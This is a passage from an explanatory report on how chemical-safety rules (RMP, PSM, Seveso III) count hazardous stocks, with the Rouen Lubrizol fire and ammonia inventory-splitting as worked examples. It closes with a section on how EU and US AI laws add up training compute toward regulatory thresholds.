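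The EPA looks at whether the container is still attached to the vehicle that brought it. A railcar that a company keeps on its own siding and uses as a storage tank is part of the stationary source. A trailer that a driver has unhitched and left on the site is part of it too, even for a short time. But the EPA considers a tank truck to be in transport if it is still hitched to its cab while it unloads, so the owner counts only what is in the hose and what has already left the truck.

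Suppose a plant never keeps more than 9,000 lb of butane in its tank, and a truck arrives with 40,000 lb. While the truck is hitched to the trailer and unloading, the owner can stay below the 10,000 lb threshold. If the driver unhitches the trailer and leaves it connected to the tank, the trailer's load counts too, and the total can reach 49,000 lb. A fire at the connection would be as serious in both cases, although a driver can move a hitched truck away. The EPA's guidance is not entirely clear on this point, because the EPA also describes transport containers connected to a site's equipment as part of the source, and notes that some transport questions were still under discussion with the Department of Transportation.

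OSHA's exclusion for trucks applies only outside the employer's boundary, so a truck unloading inside it might count under PSM even when the RMP rule excludes it.

Seveso III excludes transport outside establishments, along with "directly related intermediate temporary storage" and loading at docks, wharves and marshalling yards. A rail wagon holding 30 tonnes of chlorine in a public marshalling yard therefore doesn't count toward any site's total. If the wagon moves to a factory's private siding, which is part of the factory's installation, it makes the factory upper tier by itself, because the threshold is 25 tonnes and the directive has no exception for short peaks.

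Legislators knew this exclusion left a gap. According to the European Parliament's summary of its 1996 debate on the second directive, the member responsible for the file argued that the law should cover temporary storage sites. The Council kept the exclusion, but noted that member states could have their own rules for docks and marshalling yards to ensure an equivalent level of safety. Seveso III later narrowed the exclusion slightly by adding the words "directly related".

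The operator in the Seveso Expert Group's warehouse example relied on this exemption to leave out 16 of its 20 tonnes. Its reasoning was circular. The exemption covers temporary storage outside establishments, and the warehouse was below the threshold for being an establishment only if those 16 tonnes were already left out. If the group had accepted this argument, a busy distribution warehouse might never have to count most of its stock, since all of it is on the way to somewhere else.

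### The fire at Rouen

On 26 September 2019, a fire spread across two adjoining sites about 3 km from the centre of Rouen, in northern France. One belonged to Lubrizol, which makes additives for lubricants and fuels, and the other was a warehouse run by Normandie Logistique. *Fire on two industrial sites with adjoining storage areas* (2021), by BARPI, the French environment ministry's accident-analysis office, reports that about 9,500 tonnes burned, nearly 5,250 tonnes on Lubrizol's site and about 4,250 tonnes in the warehouse. About 2,560 tonnes of what burned in the warehouse were miscellaneous goods, mostly food gum.

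About half of the 8,000 tonnes in the warehouse belonged to Lubrizol, so the company had large stocks on both sides of the boundary. However, each site had its own operator and its own file with the authorities. Lubrizol's goods in the warehouse were combustible liquids and solids, none of which were legally classed as flammable.

The warehouse came under much lighter rules than Lubrizol. It had opened as a general store in 1953 and kept historical rights when the rules changed. The authorities had it on record under the declaration system, the lightest of France's three regimes for hazardous sites. By then its volume put it in the middle regime, registration, under a heading for combustible materials in covered warehouses. Its operator did not have to write a safety report.

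BARPI calls the Lubrizol site lower tier in its English text, but the rest of its account fits an upper-tier site. Lubrizol had a safety report, and the authorities activated an external emergency plan. The directive requires both only for upper-tier establishments. The fire also involved 584 tonnes of products in the category most hazardous to aquatic life, nearly three times the upper-tier threshold, although BARPI does not divide this figure between the two sites.

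#### Would a single total have helped?

If Lubrizol was already upper tier, counting its goods in the warehouse could not have moved it to a higher tier. Most of the liquids that burned would also have added nothing to the Seveso sum for fire and explosion, because their flash point (the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite) was above 93°C. EU law generally classes a liquid as flammable only if its flash point is 60°C or lower.

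Treating the two sites as one establishment would have required Lubrizol's safety report to cover the warehouse, including its fire protection. The warehouse had smoke detectors, but no sprinklers, no water reserve and nothing to contain leaking liquid. Lubrizol had sprinklers and a water tower, but no automatic fire detection in its outdoor storage area.

The sites were also very close together. Two of the warehouse's four buildings adjoined Lubrizol's land, and Lubrizol kept drums and large plastic containers outdoors less than 10 metres from buildings on both sites. Heat melted the plastic containers, which released their contents, and burning liquid ran downhill in what firefighters compared to a flow of lava.

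A worker at a third site called the fire brigade at 2:39 a.m. By 3 a.m. one warehouse building was fully ablaze, and the fire was spreading to two others and into Lubrizol's yard. Lubrizol's water tower ran dry after about an hour and a half. The sprinklers in one of Lubrizol's buildings then stopped, and that building burned too. Meanwhile, workers and firefighters moved a store of phosphorus pentasulphide, which gives off toxic fumes when heated, away from the flames.

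Nobody died, but nine people were briefly hospitalized, and the smoke plume stretched for 22 km. Authorities restricted the sale of farm produce, which affected more than 3,000 farms. BARPI could not establish which site the fire had started on. Witness accounts and alarms pointed to an area on both sides of the boundary, around Lubrizol's outdoor storage and a corner of two warehouse buildings. The judicial investigation was still going on when BARPI updated its account in September 2021.

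#### What the investigators concluded

The French government asked two of its advisory councils for a technical analysis. Chevet, Homobono and colleagues (2020), in *L'incendie «Lubrizol / NL Logistique» du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen*, listed how close together the two stocks were among the reasons the fire grew so fast. They also blamed the plastic containers and shortcomings in fire detection, firefighting equipment and drainage. Until then, they noted, almost everyone had thought a fire in a store of combustible but non-flammable liquids was a minor risk. They criticised the hazard study for taking too little or no account of domino effects, in which an accident in one place sets off another nearby.

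Two of their recommendations concerned how French law treated the warehouse. The first was to classify warehouses differently if they hold a large quantity of combustible liquids, including those with flash points above 93°C. The second was to require sites with historical rights to produce an expert assessment showing that they could keep operating without significant risk to people or the environment. Such sites might then face a review every ten years.

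In September 2020, according to BARPI, France amended its classification of warehouses and the requirements for them, and issued a new order on flammable and combustible liquids in mobile containers. It also changed its rules on Seveso sites and on operators' records of what they store. These changes deal with what burned at Rouen and how companies stored it. BARPI lists no change that would add one operator's stock to its neighbour's.

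BARPI does not suggest that Lubrizol used the warehouse to avoid a threshold. Lubrizol's site was upper-tier, so moving part of its stock next door would have gained it nothing unless the remaining stock fell below the upper-tier limits. Companies rent warehouse space for many ordinary reasons, and the danger would have been the same whatever Lubrizol's reason.

### What must neighbours do?

Seveso III deals with neighbouring sites through its rules on domino effects. The authority must identify establishments, or groups of them, whose position and stocks could make a major accident more likely or more serious. The operators in such a group must exchange information so that each can take account of the overall hazard in its prevention policy and in any safety report and emergency plan it has. They must also cooperate in informing the public and nearby sites that the directive does not cover,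 and in supplying information for the external emergency plan.

The domino duties do not add neighbouring sites' stocks together. Two neighbours with 15 tonnes of chlorine each are both lower tier, because each holds more than 10 tonnes but less than 25. If the authority decides that an accident at one could affect the other, they must share information, but both remain lower tier and neither has to write a safety report. Two neighbours with 8 tonnes each are outside the directive, so the domino duties do not apply to them.

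In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1994)4* (1994), the European Commission proposed going further. Authorities would have looked for groups of establishments whose combined stocks reached the upper-tier threshold and whose closeness made an accident more likely. Every establishment in such a group would have had to produce a safety report. With today's thresholds, the two neighbours with 15 tonnes of chlorine each, 30 tonnes combined, would both have needed a report. The proposal also made all the operators of a jointly controlled establishment collectively responsible for complying with the directive.

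Neither provision survived in the 1996 directive. The European Parliament's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances. Seveso II*, a summary of the Council's position, says the Council revised the domino rule to depend more on the authorities' professional judgement. This lets an authority consider the wind, the slope of the ground or a wall between two sites, which a sum of tonnes cannot reflect. It also means a company does not gain a new legal duty because its neighbour took a large delivery. But a group of small sites can hold a very large combined stock without any of them having to analyse the whole.

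The domino duties are also limited to Seveso establishments. This mattered at Rouen, where Lubrizol was the only Seveso establishment among the four regulated sites in its industrial zone. The directive therefore did not require the warehouse to exchange safety information with Lubrizol. The 1994 proposal would probably not have changed this, because it also grouped only establishments.

Lubrizol did have duties concerning neighbouring sites. Since 2015, operators have had to include in their notification to the authorities any available details of neighbouring sites that could cause or worsen a major accident, even if the directive doesn't cover those sites. An upper-tier operator must also identify possible major accidents in its safety report, and these can include a fire that starts on a neighbouring site. In 2014, two tanks of liquefied petroleum gas were removed from the land between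 Lubrizol and the warehouse under a plan to reduce the risk to neighbours, but the oil additives remained on both sides of the boundary.

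## How do operators divide stocks to stay below a threshold, and does it reduce the danger?

American cold-storage companies openly design plants to stay below a threshold, whereas the investigators at Rouen did not suggest that Lubrizol kept goods next door to avoid one. For ammonia, PSM and the RMP rule both set the threshold at 10,000 lb. EVAPCO, a maker of refrigeration equipment, reports in *Advantages of Low Charge Ammonia Systems for Operator Training & Regulatory Compliance* (2017) that staying below a threshold has become a key aim for many owners planning new plants. It calls government regulation, mainly by OSHA and the EPA, the driving force behind small packaged systems. EVAPCO sells these systems, so it has an interest in overstating demand, but it is also well placed to know what its customers ask for.

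### Several small systems

In an ammonia refrigeration system, the ammonia circulates in a closed loop. Liquid ammonia boils inside coils and takes heat from the room, then a compressor squeezes the vapour and a condenser turns it back into liquid. A conventional plant compresses the vapour in a central machine room and pipes ammonia to coils all over the building. Because the whole loop is connected, the owner has to count all the ammonia in it towards the threshold.

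A packaged unit is a complete small system with its own compressor and condenser, and it usually sits on the roof above the room it cools. A warehouse can have many of them, with no ammonia passing from one to another. EVAPCO reasons that PSM and the RMP rule would not apply in most cases, because each unit is a separate process with less than 10,000 lb of ammonia.

Packaged units divide the ammonia and also reduce the total amount, because they need no long pipes or large central vessels. A conventional plant may hold 20 to 25 lb of ammonia for each ton of refrigeration (the cooling that a ton of melting ice provides over a day), while a packaged unit may need only 3 to 5 lb. A warehouse that needs 900 tons of cooling would hold 18,000 lb at 20 lb per ton, but only 3,600 lb at 4 lb per ton. PSM would not apply to the smaller amount even if an inspector added all the units together.

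An owner can also cool a second fluid, such as glycol, and pump that around the building while the ammonia stays in the chiller. If several chillers feed the same glycol loop, the pipes linking them carry no ammonia. Under the EPA's guidance, these pipes would not make the chillers one process. OSHA's position is less certain, because OSHRC accepted indirect links at Wynnewood and the appeals court did not decide the point.

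The simplest form of inventory splitting keeps the conventional design but replaces one system of 18,000 lb with two of 9,000 lb. A company can also split its inventory when it expands. EVAPCO suggests cooling a new freezer with packaged units and leaving the existing system to cool the loading dock. Suppose the existing system holds 8,500 lb and the freezer needs another 2,500 lb. Extending the old loop would put 11,000 lb in one process, which would then need a full safety programme. If the company instead buys a separate unit and puts it far enough away, it has two processes below the threshold.

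A plant can have several systems for reasons other than avoiding the rules. OSHA's *Ammonia Refrigeration Processes & Equipment* (2010), a set of training slides for inspectors, explains that many plants grew bit by bit and now have several systems where a single larger one might make more sense. An inspector who finds two systems of 6,000 lb cannot tell from the quantities why the owner has two, but the owner's motive has no bearing on whether PSM applies.

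In another example from the slides, an employer has three separate ammonia refrigeration systems of 5,000 lb each, and PSM "maybe" applies. Ammonia can explode, and most refrigeration equipment is indoors, so an explosion at one system could break open the others. In that case, the three systems count as one process of 15,000 lb. According to the slides, PSM probably does not apply if the systems are in separate areas of the plant and no pipe connects them.

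This is more cautious than OSHA's later example of two ammonia tanks in adjoining dikes, which it counted separately. The difference is probably that the systems are indoors, where leaking gas can build up until it is concentrated enough to burn. EPA's *Hazards of Ammonia Releases at Ammonia Refrigeration Facilities (Update)* (2001), a safety alert, describes how this happened at a meat-packing plant in 1992. A forklift struck an ammonia pipe, and shortly after the workers had left, an explosion blew large holes in two sides of the building. According to the alert, pure ammonia vapour does not burn below a concentration of about 16%, but lubricating oil from the system can lower this limit to 8%. It is therefore hard to justify counting three systems in one machine room separately, even if no pipe joins them.

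### Distance and walls

An owner who divides a system also has to keep the parts from failing together, usually with distance or a fire wall, but under the American rules the parts can stay on the same site. SAFTENG's *EPA RMP & EPCRA citations @ cold storage facilities*, an entry on a process safety website, describes a company with two cold stores across a road from each other. The EPA treated them as a single stationary source, but the covered process it identified was one machine room, whose connected equipment held more than 10,000 lb of ammonia. The EPA did not need to add the ammonia in the other building, and the shared site alone would not have justified adding it. The website gives the penalties as $329,000 under the RMP rule and $90,000 under the law on reporting chemicals to the community.

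European cold stores have less reason to split their ammonia, because the lower tier starts at about 110,000 lb and moving a tank elsewhere on the same site would not change their total.

### Smaller and more frequent deliveries

A factory that consumes ammonia can stay below a threshold by keeping a smaller tank and refilling it more often, because all three regimes count the largest amount held at any one time.

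The method does little for a cold store, where the same ammonia circulates for years and deliveries only replace what has escaped. A delivery may instead take the system over the threshold. The EPA alert advises owners to keep an accurate record of the ammonia they bought to fill the system and of everything they have added since. An owner close to 10,000 lb needs this record because ammonia moves around the loop, so the level in one vessel doesn't show the total.

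Each delivery also carries a risk, and a company that halves the size of its tank and doubles its deliveries connects a hose twice as often. The alert lists hose failures during deliveries among the causes of ammonia releases, along with corrosion, leaking seals and collisions.

### Other firms and sister companies

A company can also pay another firm to store part of its stock, which then no longer counts towards the company's total. Suppose a food factory has 8,000 lb of ammonia in its system and wants a reserve of 4,000 lb. If it connects a reserve tank to the system, its total rises to 12,000 lb and the rule applies. If a chemical supplier keeps the reserve at its own depot, the factory's total stays at 8,000 lb.

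The effect on safety depends on the depot. If the supplier already runs a covered process there, the 4,000 lb of ammonia moves to a site with a full safety programme and away from the factory's neighbours, though moving it requires some truck journeys. If the other firm is a small business next door with no covered process, the ammonia may no longer count towards the factory's total but be no safer, because a fire can spread between neighbouring firms, as it did in Rouen.

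Putting part of the stock in a subsidiary's name works less well, because OSHA and the EPA both disregard the legal separation between sister companies. The Seveso definition of an operator does not mention affiliated companies, so the result under Seveso would depend on which company actually runs the location.

AI Analytics' *COLD STORAGE SOLUTIONS II*, a copy of an EPA case record, concerns four cold-storage warehouses in Lakeville, Massachusetts, owned by Cold Storage Solutions, Inc. and three sister companies. Each refrigeration system held between 5,000 and 9,000 lb of ammonia. If each warehouse had one system, the group held at least 20,000 lb in total. The EPA brought the case under the general duty clause and did not treat the ammonia as one large stock. Dividing ownership among four companies probably made no difference, because the systems would have been separate processes even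 under one owner, as long as no pipe joined them and no single accident could involve more than one.

### How often do companies split their stocks?

In the chlorine letter described earlier, OSHA added up twelve tanks that a company had hoped to count separately, but the letter was a response to a plan, not an enforcement case. Enforcement records are harder to interpret. SAFTENG's *EPA RMP Citations @ Cold Storage facility (NH3 & $85K)* reports that the EPA inspected a cold store with two refrigeration systems in September 2023 and found more than 10,000 lb of ammonia "in a process". One system alone may have been over the threshold, or the EPA may have added the two together. The case is evidence of splitting only if the owner had counted the systems separately.

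SAFTENG's *EPA RMP General Duty Clause citations @ cold storage distribution facility* describes a large distribution warehouse where a sign outside the machine room listed the ammonia charge as 9,995 lb. That is 5 lb, or about a gallon, below the threshold. The EPA said the charge was within 0.05% of the threshold, so the warehouse was likely to exceed the threshold at times. A high school and a large residential area were less than a quarter of a mile away. The EPA cited the owner under the general duty clause, and SAFTENG puts the penalty at $184,000. Cooling needs alone seem unlikely to explain a charge so close to the threshold, but the sign does not prove that anybody divided a larger stock.

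An operator's count of its own stock can be unreliable. A fruit-processing plant told the EPA in 1999 that it had 18,088 lb of ammonia. In December 2006 it declared that it actually had less than 8,000 lb and asked to leave the RMP programme, and the EPA agreed. In March 2011 the plant registered again with 16,500 lb, and by February 2016 it had expanded the system to hold up to 21,610 lb. SAFTENG's *EPA RMP Citations @ fruit processing plant and controlled temperature storage warehouse* gives this history as background to a later $53,000 penalty. The plant may have removed more than half its ammonia and later put it back, or one of its figures may have been wrong. Either way, it spent more than four years outside the programme on the basis of its own declaration.

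Single cases like these cannot show how common inventory splitting is. A researcher would need to know how much ammonia every system holds, including systems below the threshold. If owners sized their systems only by the cooling they needed, the number of systems of each size would change smoothly around 10,000 lb. A cluster just below that figure and a gap just above it would suggest that owners aim to stay below the threshold.

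The plans that owners file under the RMP rule leave out sites where every process is below the threshold, so they are not enough for this. Reports under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act would be more useful, because sites must file them if they have at least 500 lb of ammonia, according to EPA's *Accident Prevention and Response Manual for Anhydrous Ammonia Refrigeration System Operators* (2015). But a site's total does not show how the site divides its ammonia, so the researcher would also need drawings of the pipes and machine rooms, at least for a sample of sites.

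A cluster of systems just below the threshold could come from splitting or from real reductions. A company that cut its ammonia from 12,000 to 9,500 lb would add to the cluster, and so would one that divided 19,000 lb into two systems. To tell them apart, the researcher could compare each site's total ammonia with the cooling it provides, before and after PSM took effect in 1992. If owners had mostly cut their stocks, the ammonia per ton of refrigeration would have fallen. If they had mostly split them, it would have stayed about the same while the number of systems rose.

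It would also be hard to say which law caused the cluster, because the manual lists 10,000 lb as the threshold for PSM, the RMP rule, toxic release reporting and a Department of Homeland Security programme on chemical plant security.

### One vessel or two

Suppose a company can store 18,000 lb of ammonia in one vessel or in two separate vessels of 9,000 lb each. The probabilities below are illustrative and do not come from accident records. Each vessel has a 0.001 chance per year of failing by itself and releasing all its contents. There is also a 0.0001 chance per year of a shared event, such as a fire, that releases all the ammonia on the site.

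With one vessel, the chance of a release is 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.0011 a year. Multiplying this by 18,000 lb gives an expected release of 19.8 lb a year. (This is a long-run average. In nearly every year the release would be zero.)

With two vessels, the expected release has two parts:

- Separate failures: 2 × 0.001 × 9,000 lb = 18 lb a year
- The shared event: 0.0001 × 18,000 lb = 1.8 lb a year

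The total is again 19.8 lb.

| Illustrative figures | One vessel of 18,000 lb | Two vessels of 9,000 lb |
|---|---|---|
| Expected release per year | 19.8 lb | 19.8 lb |
| Chance per year of losing all 18,000 lb | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Chance per year of any release | 0.0011 | 0.0021 |

Dividing the stock cuts the chance of losing everything to about one eleventh. It also nearly doubles the chance that some ammonia escapes, from once in about 900 years to once in about 480. (The table ignores the one-in-a-million chance that both vessels fail separately in the same year.)

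The expected release would be the same with any number of vessels. If a company divides a stock Q equally among n vessels, each with a yearly failure chance p, and the shared event has a chance q, the expected release is

n × p × Q/n + q × Q = (p + q) × Q

The number of vessels cancels out, so as long as p and q stay the same, a company can lower the expected release only by holding less ammonia.

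### Does twice as much ammonia do twice as much harm?

Splitting doesn't change the expected harm if harm is proportional to the amount released, but it reduces the expected harm if harm grows faster than the amount released. Suppose that losing 18,000 lb does 100 units of harm and losing 9,000 lb does only 25. The expected harm from one vessel is 0.0011 × 100, or 0.11 units a year. From two vessels it is 0.002 × 25 + 0.0001 × 100, or 0.06 units a year, which is 45% less.

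Splitting can also raise the expected harm. If losing 9,000 lb does 71 units of harm, because the smaller release would also hurt most of the people the larger one would, the expected harm from two vessels is about 0.15 units, 38% more than without splitting.

Even a small ammonia release can injure many people, though a large one can spread much further. In 1989 a frozen-pizza plant released up to 45,000 lb of ammonia. The cloud was 24 city blocks long, according to the EPA alert, and nearly all of the town's 6,500 residents had to leave. An enforcement alert by the EPA (2015) describes a 2009 release at Columbus Manufacturing in San Francisco. Just over 200 lb escaped, about 2% of the threshold, yet nearly 30 people from a building downwind sought medical attention and 17 went to hospital. The company later agreed to spend $6 million on making the plant safer.

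The number of people hurt is not proportional to the pounds released. The EPA manual describes a cold store in Alabama that released more than 32,000 lb in August 2010, sending 32 workers from outside the site to hospital. That release was about 160 times as large as the one at Columbus Manufacturing but sent only about twice as many people to hospital. A poultry plant in the same state released 32,000 lb the following March, and about 150 people went to hospital. The wind and the number of people nearby probably account for much of the difference. Agencies tend to write about releases that hurt people, so these cases cannot give an average number of injuries, but they show that a system holding far less than 10,000 lb can injure the neighbours.

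Splitting is therefore most useful when a full release would reach people whom a half release would not. If 18,000 lb would reach the nearest houses but 9,000 lb would not, splitting lowers the yearly chance of a cloud reaching them from 0.0011 to 0.0001. It does little to protect a school beside the plant, because either amount would reach it.

Workers gain less than the public does from dividing a stock. For a mechanic standing beside a broken pipe, the first few hundred pounds released may be as deadly as the whole stock, so the mechanic's danger depends on the chance of any release, which splitting raises. The case for dividing stocks is therefore stronger under a law that protects the public, such as the RMP rule, than under one that protects employees, such as PSM.

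### Shared causes and extra equipment

The likelihood of the shared event limits how much splitting can reduce the danger. If the event's yearly chance were 0.001, the same as for a single vessel's failure, splitting would only halve the chance of losing everything, from 0.002 to 0.001. If it were 0.00001, splitting would cut the chance of losing everything from 0.00101 to about 0.00001, a factor of about 100. Splitting a stock between two adjacent tanks barely reduces the danger if the most likely accident is a fire that reaches both. Distance and fire walls help by making a shared event less likely.

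A fire wall cannot stop an earthquake or a flood from reaching both ends of a yard. Human error can also affect several systems at once. If one contractor fits the wrong valve in both machine rooms, each system becomes more likely to fail, though perhaps in different years.

Packaged units have the same weakness. EVAPCO points out that owners with several identical units can train staff once, with one set of procedures. This should make mistakes rarer, but a fault in the design or the procedures would affect every unit on the roof.

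Two systems also need more equipment than one, so workers have more to open and drain each year. According to the OSHA slides, a large share of ammonia releases happen during maintenance, when workers open pipes, pumps or vessels. Ammonia can also escape when workers drain oil from refrigeration systems. If the extra work raised each system's own chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.0015, the expected release from the two systems would rise from 19.8 to 28.8 lb a year.

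Extra deliveries to a smaller tank can also cancel the benefit of holding less stock. Suppose a factory uses 90,000 lb of ammonia a year. It can have an 18,000 lb tank and take 6 deliveries of 15,000 lb, or a 9,000 lb tank and take 12 deliveries of 7,500 lb. With the original failure rates, and counting each tank as full, the smaller tank reduces the expected release from 19.8 to 9.9 lb a year because it holds half the stock. The 6 extra deliveries cancel this reduction if each releases 1.65 lb on average, for example if one delivery in 1,000 loses 1,650 lb. This calculation leaves out road accidents, which endanger people who live nowhere near the factory.

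### What the owner stops doing

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that the company takes equal care above and below the threshold. But companies often split inventories to avoid duties such as hazard analysis, inspection and training, which are meant to make failures rarer.

Suppose, again for illustration, that complying with PSM halves a system's own chance of failure, from 0.001 to 0.0005 a year, and does not affect the shared event. The table compares four ways to cool the warehouse that needs 900 tons of refrigeration.

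| Arrangement | Total ammonia | Chance per year of losing it all | Expected release per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system under PSM | 18,000 lb | 0.0006 | 10.8 lb |
| Two well-separated systems of 9,000 lb, no PSM | 18,000 lb | 0.0001 | 19.8 lb |
| One connected system, half owned by an unrelated firm, no PSM | 18,000 lb | 0.0011 | 19.8 lb |
| Nine packaged units of 400 lb, no PSM | 3,600 lb | 0.0001 | 4.0 lb |

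Splitting one large system into two well-separated ones makes the worst accident six times less likely but raises the expected release by 83%. Selling half the system to another firm is worse on both measures, because the ammonia stays where it was and nobody has to run the safety programme. The packaged units do best, even without PSM, because they hold so much less ammonia. They are still more likely than one large system to have a small leak, since any of the nine can fail.

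The result for the two separate systems depends heavily on how much PSM achieves. According to an estimate in the EPA manual, better training, procedures and communication could prevent up to 96% of reported ammonia accidents in four Midwestern states. If PSM achieved anything close to that, avoiding it would be a serious loss. But employers do not always comply. According to the OSHA slides, inspectors found 6,440 violations in 1,638 PSM inspections of food factories and refrigerated warehouses from 1992 to 2008, or about 4 per inspection. An owner who would have neglected PSM anyway loses little safety by avoiding it.

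### The general duty clause

An owner whose stock is below the threshold must still comply with the general duty clause of the Clean Air Act. According to an EPA order reproduced in SAFTENG's *EPA RMP GDC citations @ refrigerated warehouse and storage facilities*, the owner must identify the hazards of a release using appropriate techniques, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release that happens. OSHA enforces a separate general duty to protect employees, so a refrigeration system with 9,000 lb of ammonia is subject to both.

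The clause does not specify which documents an owner must keep or how often to repeat a hazard review. In practice, the EPA compares the plant with the industry's recommendations. EVAPCO advises owners of small systems to follow the Ammonia Refrigeration Management programme, guidelines from the International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration, the industry's technical association.

In the Lakeville case, the EPA found that the four companies had fallen short of industry standards for systems of their size. According to AI Analytics, they had not identified hazards by recognised methods, kept adequate documents about the systems, labelled the equipment properly or maintained up-to-date emergency plans. Most of these failings would also have violated the RMP rule if the systems had held more than 10,000 lb of ammonia. While the inspectors were at one of the warehouses, ammonia leaked and everyone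 had to leave.

The penalties can be substantial. SAFTENG gives the penalty as $179,000 for the warehouse in the order quoted above, which had about 8,285 lb of ammonia. SAFTENG's *EPA issues RMP GDC citations @ cold storage warehouse and distribution facility* reports a $122,000 settlement, with a safety project, for a Rhode Island site with about 8,700 lb. A food company with 5,913 lb paid $119,000 and took on a $300,000 project, according to SAFTENG's *EPA RMP GDC @ food facility (NH3 & $119K w/ $300K SEP)*.

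The EPA also applies the clause to sites with much smaller systems. In SAFTENG's *EPA RMP GDC citations @ seafood processing and cold storage facility*, one site had a system of 1,543 lb and another of 7,075 lb. Together they held 8,618 lb, so a single combined system would also have been below the threshold. The penalty was $20,000, plus a project worth $129,000.

The penalties in the three RMP cases above were $53,000, $85,000 and $329,000. The general duty penalties fall within that range, except for the seafood plant's $20,000, so an owner cannot count on a smaller penalty below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the penalties depend on what each owner did wrong. An owner below the threshold still saves the yearly cost of the full programme and is less likely to be inspected before something goes wrong. In the two years before its 2001 alert, the EPA's mid-Atlantic office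 audited 32 refrigeration systems that were under the RMP rule. It also made 17 general duty inspections of systems outside the rule, all of which had already had a near miss.

More recently, the EPA has tried to reach small plants earlier. AI Analytics' *NORTHFORD ICE PAVILION* describes a December 2021 settlement between the EPA and an ice rink in Connecticut, made under a pilot scheme for ammonia systems below 10,000 lb. Under the scheme, the EPA uses a shortened settlement procedure and checks whether the owner has completed a hazard review. An owner who has divided a stock needs this review more than any other part of the RMP programme, because it should show whether the two halves could still fail together.

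The clause also makes it less important to measure a stock exactly. At the warehouse with 9,995 lb on its sign, the EPA could cite the owner without proving that the system had ever held more than 10,000 lb. But the agency had to show what was unsafe about the plant, whereas under the RMP rule a missing plan or hazard analysis would have been a violation in itself.

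## How do AI laws add up the computation used to train a model?

The European Union, California and New York all place duties on a company once it has used a set amount of computation to train an AI model. The usual unit for this training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation with decimal numbers. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two American states set theirs ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

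The chemical regimes go by the largest stock held at any one time, but the AI laws count the operations that go into a model however long the training takes, so a developer cannot lower the total by training more slowly. Lawmakers count these operations as a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do, since the operations are not dangerous in themselves, as ammonia is.

### Why lawmakers chose computation

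Developers of language models begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. A bigger model that trains on more text usually ends up more capable, and it also takes more computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for large language models:

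C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute, C, is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 8×10²⁴ FLOP to train.

A developer can also work out the computation from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of the Commission's examples, each chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and reaches half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations.

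Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, quote an earlier paper by Heim and Koessler on the advantages of using training compute as a measure. Training compute rises with capability and risk, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can check the figure. The timing matters to regulators because developers allocate chips before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A high threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford that much computation.

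When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to an essay by writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. It therefore made little difference at the time whether a law counted the rest.

### The European presumption

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If the cumulative computation used to train such a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

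The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects the provider to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to track its actual and expected computation for the rest of the model's life.

An AI provider whose model exceeds the computation threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, whereas a Seveso operator cannot escape its duties by arguing that its own 60 tonnes of ammonia are harmless. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

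The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

### What the Commission counts

According to a recital to the Act (a passage that explains its provisions), cumulative compute covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. These include pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material that an AI model has produced) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples).

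The Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes computation that directly changes the parameters and computation used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access, even if the provider discards some of that data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10.

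A developer may also build a model from existing ones, by averaging their parameters or by starting from another model's parameters instead of random numbers. In either case, the developer adds the computation used to train the earlier models to the new model's total.

The recital refers to activities before deployment, but the Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run until it goes out of use. Later training by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, counts toward that model's total even after release. A provider therefore can't restart the count by giving an updated version a new name.

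The guidelines also list computation that a provider need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that do not improve the model
- research that helps only by teaching the staff something, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training the parent model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model
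- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores answers during training
- repeating calculations to save memory

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other public material. That reason is convincing for data a developer finds online, but much less so for data the developer generated and published itself, since it knows what it made.

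The exemption for distillation covers only the computation used to train the original model. If the developer runs that model to produce private training data, that computation counts as synthetic data generation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's computation when a developer distils it into a smaller version. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the list of exemptions, but it has some support in the Commission's broad idea of a model, since the guidelines name distillation among the techniques that make it harder to distinguish one model from the next. If a distilled version is legally still the same model, it would keep the original's status whatever its own computation total. The guidelines do not settle how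 this applies to a smaller model with its own parameters.

All these rules on cumulative compute concern the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can also generate language, or turn text into images or video. For the lower threshold, a developer counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters. It would therefore leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data, including private synthetic data that it would count toward the higher threshold.

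### A total just above the line

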